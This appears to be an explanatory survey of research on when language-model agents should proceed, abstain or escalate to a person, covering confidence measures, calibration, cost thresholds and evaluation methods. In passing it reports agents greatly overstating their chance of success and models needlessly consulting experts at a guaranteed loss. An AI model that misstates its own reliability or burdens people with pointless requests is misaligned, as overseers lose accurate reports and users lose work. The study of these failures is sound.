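# Whether language-model agents' escalation decisions track their actual probability of failure

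## Asking, stopping and proceeding: the basic ideas

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment system, to pursue a goal that a person has set over many steps. Much of its value comes from working unsupervised, but it must then repeatedly decide whether to carry on, stop or check with somebody first, a choice that a human employee would make by judgement.

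Suppose a coding agent has written a patch for a fault in a login service, and the patch may or may not work. The agent can proceed, which here means submitting the patch without consulting anyone. It can abstain, which means not submitting it. Or it can escalate, which means asking an engineer or a stronger system to review the patch and decide what to do. The best option depends on how likely the patch is to fail, how much harm a bad patch would do, and how disruptive it would be to interrupt an engineer.

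*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, that inspected a finished repair to an authentication service, found it correct and complete, and put its probability of success at 92%. The patch failed. One failure does not prove the estimate wrong, because even if such estimates are accurate, about eight in every hundred patches rated 92% should fail. Checking the estimate requires collecting many patches rated around 92% and counting how many work. The failure probability is likewise measured over repeated or similar attempts, as the share that would fail if the agent proceeded.

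If escalation is to follow risk, three things have to line up:

failure probability → the agent's estimate of it → the decision to proceed, abstain or ask

An agent's estimate of its probability of failure should rise and fall with the actual probability, and the agent should ask more often when the estimate is higher. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) explains the step from estimate to decision with a two-stage account taken from research on human and animal judgement. The model first forms a confidence signal, then answers if the signal is above a threshold and abstains if it is below. The switch can be gradual, so a model near the threshold sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

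An agent can make poor escalation decisions because it misjudges how likely it is to fail. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted 77% success. With estimates like that, even a sensible threshold for escalating lets bad patches through. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this kind of error metacognitive miscalibration. They also use the term for underconfidence, as when a model calls a tool for a task it could have done from its own knowledge.

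An agent's decision to ask for help can also fail to follow from its estimate of its own accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports on seven models that could answer a question alone or consult an expert. All seven kept consulting even when a consultation guaranteed a lower score, a choice that no estimate of their own accuracy could justify. At the highest penalty for waiting, rates of asking still ranged from 20.8% to 94.1%.

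The two breaks can also mask each other. An overconfident agent that asks even when it estimates a low risk of failure may ask roughly as often as it should, but about the wrong cases. Or an agent may ask whenever a task mentions a production database. If such tasks happen to be hard, its questions will track failure quite well even though it doesn't use any estimate of failure.

### Three ways to read confidence

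Failure can be counted from outside. The agent's estimate has to be read off the model, and researchers look in three places.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. It requires only text output, so it works with closed commercial models, but it depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Across the same questions, the two sets of answers had a rank correlation of 0.13, below the 0.60 minimum the researchers had set in advance for treating them as the same quantity. These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

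Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" can be read as the model's confidence in B. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own proposed answer and reads off the probability of the token for "true". Longer answers are harder to score because one meaning can be worded in many ways. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which split the probability between them. Actions are harder still, because two different database queries can return the same result, and the same query can return different results after the database changes.

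Researchers estimate internal confidence from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) recorded activations on 3,000 trivia questions and trained one set of probes to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the decision changes. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial agents do not have.

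Measures of a model's confidence often disagree. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had lower calibration error than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, which suggests that models contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. Researchers have not settled whether stated confidence or token-probability confidence is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and its own experiments show that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for identical answers.

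There is reason for some caution about probes too. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would contradict itself across repeated samples. On factual questions, the probes seemed to work from the earliest layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a classifier given only the question's text did as well as the early-layer probe, so these probes may be detecting wording typical of hard questions.

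### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever reading one takes, a confidence signal should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so about 80% of the cases rated 80% succeed. Discrimination means that successes are ranked above failures, whatever the absolute numbers. A signal can have either property without the other, as an example with ten invented attempts shows.

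| Case | Outcome | Constant signal | Inflated signal | Informative signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | success | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | success | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | success | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | success | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | failure | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 7 | failure | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 8 | failure | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 9 | failure | 50% | 85% | 20% |
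| 10 | failure | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated because half the attempts succeed, but it is useless for choosing among them. The inflated signal ranks every success above every failure but is overconfident, averaging 90% although only 50% of attempts succeed.

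If the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is below 60%, it asks on all ten attempts with the constant signal. With the inflated signal it never asks, and five failures go through. With the informative signal it asks five times, four of them about attempts that would have failed, and one failure goes through. If the threshold is raised to 90%, the agent with the inflated signal asks about all five failures and nothing else. No threshold can do this for the constant signal, because its confidence is the same on every attempt. For escalation, poor discrimination is therefore a more serious defect than inflated confidence, provided that somebody can observe enough outcomes to find the right threshold.

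Three formulas put numbers on this. In each, *c* is the confidence and *y* is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{success}} > c_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{success}} = c_{\text{failure}})$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every success above every failure gives 1.

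$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\,\right|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between success rate and mean confidence across bins of cases with similar confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it penalises faults of both kinds.

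The Brier score also gives the best expected score to an honest probability, which matters for training. If an attempt has a 70% chance of success, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25. Calibration error lacks this property, and its value also depends on the choice of bins.

Calibration is often easy to repair. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's raw scores on multiple-choice questions by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities, which gave a calibration error of 0.046. They had fitted that constant on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The division doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC was 0.90 before it as well.

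The opposite defect also appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the average. In nine of ten combinations of model and question set, the adjusted figure never rose above 50%. Choosing by calibration error alone would have meant picking stated confidence, but agreement was the better guide to when to ask. It separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, as measured by resolution, and had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

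### From single answers to whole runs

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced much of this vocabulary to language-model research. The Anthropic team found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It then trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before producing one. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target, which is one minus the failure probability in the sense above. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised its prediction for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame from 18% to 78%. Results were less consistent outside trivia. On arithmetic, the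 trivia-trained predictor ranked questions very well (0.928), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and on a story-completion task it did little better than chance (0.606). When two models of similar ability were compared, each gave only slightly higher P(IK) to questions that it alone got right than to those that only the other got right, about 0.47 against 0.41. This suggests that much of the signal was probably general difficulty, with a little self-knowledge.

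A year later, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) connected a confidence signal to a request for help. Its system, KnowNo, plans a robot's actions when instructions may be ambiguous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is one plastic bowl and one metal one. A language model lists candidate next steps and gives each a probability. A statistical method called conformal prediction then uses about 400 example scenarios with known right answers to set a cutoff that the right step clears as often as the user requires. The robot acts if only one candidate clears the cutoff and asks if several do. In 50 trials of sorting toy food on a table, with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, against 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. The cutoff's guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are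 poor, but the robot then asks more often. On kitchen tasks, it needed help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, and 67% with the original model. The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, that the person answers truthfully and that the arm carries out the plan. The robot often needed to know only what the user intended, which a person can supply in a word, whereas an engineer asked about a doubtful patch may have to investigate before answering.

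Agents now run much longer tasks. The coding problems that Kaddour and colleagues used require changing an average of 107 lines across four files, and the agent reads, edits and runs commands along the way. Failure in such a task is judged over the whole run, so Kaddour and colleagues replace P(IK) with P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the target at each step as the probability that the run will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Many different actions may be acceptable at a given step, so often only the end of the run can be clearly judged right or wrong.

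An agent can estimate its chance of success accurately at each step and still misjudge its chance of completing the run. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps whose outcomes depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that rates each at 50% is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the ratings gives 25% for the run. But if both steps need heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. Small risks also accumulate over long runs. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, given that none has occurred so far, a 50-step run succeeds only about 60% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed more often than this calculation suggests, so a test of its confidence has to use the observed outcome of the whole run, not a product of step scores.

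## When asking is worth its cost

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work, and one that never asks passes on all its mistakes. Where to draw the line between them depends on what a question costs and what a mistake costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work this out for an agent that makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and then either implements it or hands it to a person. Handing it over always costs the person some time, $c_{\text{ask}}$. Implementing it costs nothing if the decision is right and a larger amount, $c_{\text{error}}$, if it is wrong. If the decision is right with probability $p$, implementing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}$, so the agent should escalate when

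$$c_{\text{ask}} < (1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}}.$$

This threshold minimises expected cost for an agent whose estimates of $p$ are accurate (their Theorem 1). Equivalently, the agent should ask when its failure probability is above $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{error}}$.

Suppose an engineer needs 5 minutes to review a patch and 60 minutes to clean up after a bad one. The agent should then ask for a review whenever the probability of failure is above 5/60, or 8.3%, which means whenever its confidence is below 91.7%. The authentication patch that a reviewing agent rated at 92% was just above that threshold. If that estimate was accurate, the expected cleanup time from submitting the patch without asking was 4.8 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for a review, so submitting was the better choice even though the patch turned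 out to be faulty.

Research on abstention usually keeps score in points. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$. Answering has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

This is the same rule in other units. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores $1+L$ less. The ratio of these losses is $1/(1+L)$, and subtracting it from 1 gives $L/(1+L)$. The patch example corresponds to a penalty of 11 points. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow introduced in 1957 for automatic classifiers. Under Chow's rule, if a question has two possible answers and the threshold is 50% or lower, abstaining is never better than answering, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

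Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A test that counts only right answers has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and the best strategy is always to guess. They recommend writing the penalty into the question because the right threshold depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. Even an agent that knows its own abilities perfectly cannot work out from them how much a mistake would harm somebody else.

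### What a wrong estimate costs

An agent that fails on 20% of some class of patches but estimates its failure rate at 5% will submit them all, because its estimate is below the 8.3% threshold for asking. The expected loss is 12 minutes per patch, while asking would have taken 5, so the agent wastes an average of 7 minutes on each one. An agent that fails 2% of the time but expects to fail 15% of the time will ask for a 5-minute review to avoid an expected loss of 1.2 minutes.

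The time wasted by a wrong choice is the minutes lost to an error multiplied by the distance between the failure probability and the threshold, here 60 × (20% − 8.3%) = 7 minutes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the points version, $(1+L)$ times the distance, but measures the distance from the model's stated confidence because its question is whether a model acts sensibly given that confidence. Needless caution can waste at most the 5 minutes of a review, while misplaced confidence can waste up to 55. A bad estimate does no harm unless it changes the decision. For example, an agent that fails 40% of the time but expects to fail 20% still asks, which is the right choice.

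Theorem 2 in *Act or Escalate?* covers an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount. Overconfidence of 15 percentage points has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 15 points, so in the patch example the agent asks only when its actual chance of success is below 76.7%. Patches with a chance of success between 76.7% and 91.7% go through without the review they needed. The expected loss grows with the bias in either direction, provided that some tasks fall in the affected range. It grows faster than the bias because a larger bias lets through more tasks, and the added ones are riskier. If all failure probabilities from 0 to 100% were equally common, a bias of 15 points would waste an average of 0.7 minutes per patch, and a bias of 30 points would waste 2.7.

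Raising the threshold can offset a constant bias, as it did for the inflated signal in the earlier table of ten attempts, but real biases are less regular. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. No single adjustment can correct errors in both directions.

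Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a bound that allows for errors of any shape. In this model, which Shaikh calls Bayesian self-escalation, a small "junior" language model updates an estimate of its chance of success as it writes and can hand the task to a larger "senior" model at any step. The senior model is right with probability $q$. At the last step, the junior should hand over if its chance of success is below

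$$q - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}},$$

which becomes the earlier threshold when the senior is always right. Let $b$ be the best estimate that the available signals allow and $\hat b$ the estimate that the junior actually uses. With a threshold $\tau$, the expected loss from using $\hat b$ in place of $b$ (the "regret") satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le c_{\text{error}}\,\mathbb{E}\,|b-\hat b| \;+\; |g(\tau)|\;P(b \text{ and } \hat b \text{ fall on opposite sides of } \tau).$$

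Here $g(\tau)$ is the difference in expected cost between finishing a task alone and handing it over, when the task is exactly at the threshold. At the right threshold the two options have the same expected cost, so $g(\tau)$ is zero and the loss is at most the cost of an error times the average error in the estimate.

When the threshold for handing over is wrong, a tiny misjudgement of the chance of success can cause a large loss. In Shaikh's example, an error carries a loss of 1, handing over carries a loss of 0.15, and the senior is right 90% of the time, so the right threshold is 0.75. Suppose the junior instead uses 0.5 and estimates its chance of success at 0.51 when the best estimate is 0.49. It finishes alone, with an expected loss of 0.51, when handing over would have had an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The misjudgement of 0.02 has added 0.26 to the expected loss. With the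 threshold at 0.75, the junior would have handed over on either estimate, and the misjudgement would have added nothing. Shaikh had claimed in an earlier draft that the simpler bound held at every threshold, and retracted the claim because of this case.

Shaikh concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the decision rule. The example limits that conclusion. Even a junior with perfect estimates would lose by using a threshold of 0.5, because it would finish alone on every task with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.75. The conclusion holds once somebody has worked out the costs and set the threshold accordingly.

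The Brier score tracks that improvement better than calibration error does. At the right threshold, the regret is at most $c_{\text{error}}$ times the square root of the gap in Brier score between the junior's estimate and the best available one. In the table of ten attempts, the constant signal's Brier score was 0.09 worse than the informative signal's. Since $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, an agent that used the constant signal when the informative one was available might lose up to $0.3\,c_{\text{error}}$ per attempt.

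The worst case for any such system is a failure that looks like a success. Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks and gave some of the failing ones the signals of successful ones. With no disguised failures, the system was right 95.2% of the time and handed over 47% of tasks. When 30% of failures were disguised, it was right 85.7% of the time and handed over 37%. The agent asked for help less often as more of its failures went undetected. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because the disguised failures and the successes have the same signals.

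### When help does not fix the failure

Everything in the patch example assumes that the engineer catches every fault. If a review fixes only half of the bad patches, asking still costs 5 minutes but saves only half as much, and the threshold doubles to 16.7%. In general, with a repair rate $r$ (the share of failures that help turns into successes), an agent with failure probability $f$ should ask when

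$$f \times r \times c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{ask}}.$$

Repair rates can be well below 1. Shaikh also ran two real coding models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, a repair rate of 55.7%, which would put the threshold in the patch example at 15%. The totals also imply that the larger model failed six tasks that the smaller one had solved. When help can turn a correct solution into a failure, the agent has to subtract that risk from the benefit of asking.

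If review fixes the same share of failures on every task, that share affects the threshold for asking but not the order of tasks, so the agent should still ask about the riskiest ones. The order changes when some failures are easier to fix than others. Suppose one patch has a 40% chance of failing, for reasons a reviewer would spot only one time in ten, and another has a 15% chance of failing through a slip a reviewer would catch nine times in ten. If each failure loses 60 minutes, review saves an expected 2.4 minutes on the first patch and 8.1 on the second. If a review takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask only about the second patch, even though it is less likely to fail. The agent still needs the failure probability to decide whether to submit the first patch, since submitting it loses an expected 24 minutes and the agent should abstain if dropping it would lose less.

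*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the output, given the task and what the agent has produced alone. Where answers are simply right or wrong, this is the probability that the agent is wrong and would be right with help, or $f \times r$. The paper calls it missed support when the agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. It proves that the policy that asks least often while keeping missed support below a chosen rate is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a cutoff. Since every request counts equally, the way to make the fewest is to choose those most likely to help.

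*LEASH* (2026) makes a similar argument about weaker computer-use agents that can call on stronger ones. If an agent can hand off only a fixed share of its tasks, it catches the most failures by handing off those with the highest estimated risk. Under such a quota, all that matters is how well the estimates rank tasks by risk (discrimination). But catching a failure helps only if the stronger agent can repair it, so handing off the riskiest tasks repairs the most failures only when repair rates are similar across tasks.

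Confidence was an unreliable guide to the value of support in experiments by Kiyani and colleagues, who also built an algorithm that learns this value online. They tested three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, and compared ways of deciding when to ask at equal rates of missed support. Using the model's confidence signal to decide took fewer requests than leaving the choice to the model in some combinations, such as household planning with Qwen-2.5-7B, and far more in others, such as database questions with the same model. The comparison does not show why confidence was unreliable. The signal may have been a poor measure of how often the model was wrong, or it may have measured that well without indicating which errors help could fix.

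Their measure also counts every missed improvement equally, however much is at stake, unless the user defines a graded version. It does not penalise help that makes the output worse.

### Questions whose answers change nothing

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the cost comparison to cases where the agent is unsure what the user wants and can ask a question. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to each question it could ask, and calculates how much better its best action would be on average once it had the answer. It asks the most valuable question if the gain exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts without asking. For example, if only one of the 9:00 and 9:10 trains has seats left, the agent has no reason to ask which one a traveller prefers, even if it is completely uncertain.

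According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has value only if it changes what the agent believes, what it has authority to do, or how good its options are. The need for authority explains why an agent might ask even when it is sure to succeed. For example, it may need permission to make a payment that it can make flawlessly.

Agents can ask fewer questions if they choose them by the value of the answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an agent that did this satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better on household tasks than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked a fifth as many. It also asked less when users could easily correct the result afterwards, as the threshold predicts. If the engineer could undo a bad patch in 6 minutes rather than 60, a 5-minute review would be worthwhile only for patches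 with more than an 83% chance of failing.

### The cost of attention

So far, every question has counted as a fixed loss of 5 minutes. In practice the loss depends on when the agent asks and who else is waiting. Shaikh simulated the effect of timing for a single agent. When another step of work takes little effort and brings new evidence, the agent does better to wait before handing over. The best policy handed over before the last step only if the chance of success fell below about 2% to 8%, and applied the full 75% threshold only at the last step. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. A rule that ignored the possibility of asking later escalated 68%, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right with a higher total loss. An agent with a 30% chance of success may therefore be right to carry on in the middle of a task. However, nothing in the simulation can go wrong before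 the final answer, whereas an agent that sends emails or deletes files as it works can do damage while it waits for more evidence.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that can put questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the missing information or do work that does not depend on it, and it can do either while a question is waiting. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

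Whether an agent should ask depends partly on how much other work it has. In one example, the missing information has a 50% chance of being in the records, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An otherwise identical agent with one unit of other work should ask at once, because it can do that work while the person answers. The chance that the person has to answer is 50% with the first agent and 75% with the second, although both agents are equally uncertain.

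The best order for answering agents' questions also depends on which other agents are waiting. Suppose that task A is urgent and its missing information is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its information probably is not. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a task C that only the person can resolve is also waiting, B should come first, because the agent on A will probably find its information without help, leaving the person free for C. The order changes even though A and B have not, so no score calculated for each task separately, whether from its risk, its urgency or both, can always put the questions in the best order.

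Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that considers how much a question would delay other tasks when deciding whether to ask it. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with simple rules such as always asking. They also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents carry out purchasing tasks. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored delays to other tasks, though there were only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. With searches just as expensive but the person always available, the two policies cost the same.

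These agents never act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct, so the model doesn't cover the risk of a wrong action. It does show that the burden of asking varies. If a question about a patch also delays another agent by 10 minutes, the total time lost by asking rises from 5 minutes to 15, and the threshold for asking rises from 8.3% to 25%.

### Which departures are mistakes

These invented cases differ in more than their risk, and the rule $f \times r \times c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{ask}}$ gives quite different answers for them. Costs are in minutes.

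| Task | Failure probability | Share of failures that help fixes | Cost of an error | Expected saving from asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that the user can easily correct | 50% | 100% | 6 | 3 | 5 | no |
| Patch with an obscure fault | 40% | 10% | 60 | 2.4 | 5 | no |
| Ordinary patch | 20% | 100% | 60 | 12 | 5 | yes |
| Ordinary patch, engineer in demand | 20% | 100% | 60 | 12 | 15 | no |
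| Change to a production database | 1% | 100% | 6,000 | 60 | 5 | yes |

An agent that followed this table would correctly ask about the task least likely to fail and not about the two most likely to fail. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents in software engineering, similarly recommends that people review work that is contested, exceeds the agent's authority or could have serious consequences. It also warns that people who see only the rare, hard cases lose the practice they need to judge them. If so, escalating very rarely could lower the repair rate used to set the escalation threshold.

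When tasks have the same stakes, cost of asking and chance that help works, none of these excuses applies, and an agent that asks about patches with a 5% chance of failing but submits those with a 20% chance is making a mistake, whether it has misjudged the risk or ignored its own estimate. Using the same threshold for a draft and a production database is also a mistake, even if the agent's confidence is perfectly accurate. The seven models that kept consulting an expert at a guaranteed loss made a third mistake, which is asking when no answer could be worth the cost. Over a mixed set of tasks, a weak correlation between asking and failing could come from any of these mistakes or from good judgement, and separating them requires tasks on which the costs and the usefulness of help are known.

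## How to test whether escalation follows failure

Asking for help removes part of the evidence that a test needs. For example, if a coding agent asks an engineer to take over instead of submitting a patch, nobody learns whether its patch would have failed.

Suppose an agent handles 100 patches, submits 60 and hands over 40, and 12 of the submitted ones fail. The agent's log doesn't show how many of the other 40 would have failed, so its failure rate without help could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. If 8 of the 40 would have failed, the rate is 20% in both groups, and the agent did no better than if it had chosen which patches to hand over at random. If 30 would have failed, it handed over most of the bad patches.

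*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this gap. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty with software for approving small loans. When a loan officer had refused an applicant whom the software would have accepted, there was no repayment record to check. Without further assumptions, such data give only a range for the software's performance, and the range widens as the share of these cases grows.

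### Forced attempts

A tester can make an agent attempt every task, including those it would escalate. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with factual questions. Models were first allowed to refuse. The researchers then repeated only the questions each model had refused, with a new prompt telling it always to answer. From the results they estimated a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. One refusal decision and one answer per question are not enough to determine either probability, so the estimate assumes a particular statistical link between them (a Gaussian copula).

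Pan and colleagues also used four prompts to make five models more or less cautious. Relative to their averages, refusal rates varied about four times as much as the index. The prompts mostly changed how often a model refused and had little effect on how well it chose what to refuse. On questions generated from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48 across five models; a score of 1 would mean that refusals followed errors perfectly.

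One way to test an agent is to run each task several times with the option to ask for help and several times without it. The first set of runs estimates how often the agent asks, and the second estimates its probability of failure. Each task needs a fair number of runs without the option, because with only ten, the estimate for a task that the agent fails half the time has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

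The opposite experiment is to force the agent to ask, which tests whether help works. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents with different kinds of simulated users, required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every run. Across 296 combinations of task and user, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the average task-completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference within the margin of error. The agent also took about a third more steps. Apparently, either most of the questions it had left unasked were not worth asking, or it asked the wrong ones when forced.

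Forced attempts are harder to interpret when the agent changes its surroundings as it works. Attempts from the start of a task measure the probability of failure at that point. By step 30, the agent may have run tests, edited files and sent an email, and its chance of failing from there may be quite different.

The value of an answer changes during a run too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task's instructions, disabled the agent's ability to ask, and supplied the information at a set point in the run. In one set of tool-use tasks, when the missing piece was the goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if the information came after 10% of the run. It was 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%, by which point the agent did no better than with no clarification at all (0.40). They explain this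 with a simple bound,

$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $\text{VOI}(t)$ is the value of the information at time $t$ and $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. Their model treats those actions as impossible to undo.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves the conversation, agent state, tool state and random seed before each user turn, then resumes from that point with a different user reply. The same method would let a tester return to the point where an agent asked a question and make it continue without an answer, as many times as necessary. This works in a simulation, but a tester can't undo real actions such as sending an email. An agent told that no answer is coming may also behave more carefully than one that never considered asking.

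### Hard tasks and failing runs

Even after forced attempts have supplied the missing outcomes, a strong link between escalation and failure can still mislead, because some tasks are harder than others and some runs of the same task go worse than others. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, starting with two coding tasks from the Django web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once.

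A predictor could assign every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without using any information from the run. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round, so the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so they tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because every run gets the same score.

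The general formula weights the two kinds of pair by how common they are:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from the same task and the same model, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the Django example, $w$ is 18%. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because each new task forms pairs with all the others. In the large collections of runs for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled score contained almost no information about whether a predictor could tell a failing run from a successful one on the same task by the same model. Many benchmarks have only one attempt per problem, which makes $w$ exactly zero, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*.

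Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gathered public collections of runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The largest has about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama-3 models, and another has 67,000 by Qwen3-Coder-480B. A third, LiveClawBench, covers 17 models and ten kinds of work. The researchers trained predictors on what an agent had done so far in a run, such as the length of its messages, its errors and its repeated actions. They compared these predictors with a "difficulty oracle" that used only how often the same model had failed the same task in other runs.

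| Runs | What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 models, coding | task's failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| | first 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| | first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| | first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| | first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | task's failure rate only | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| | first 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

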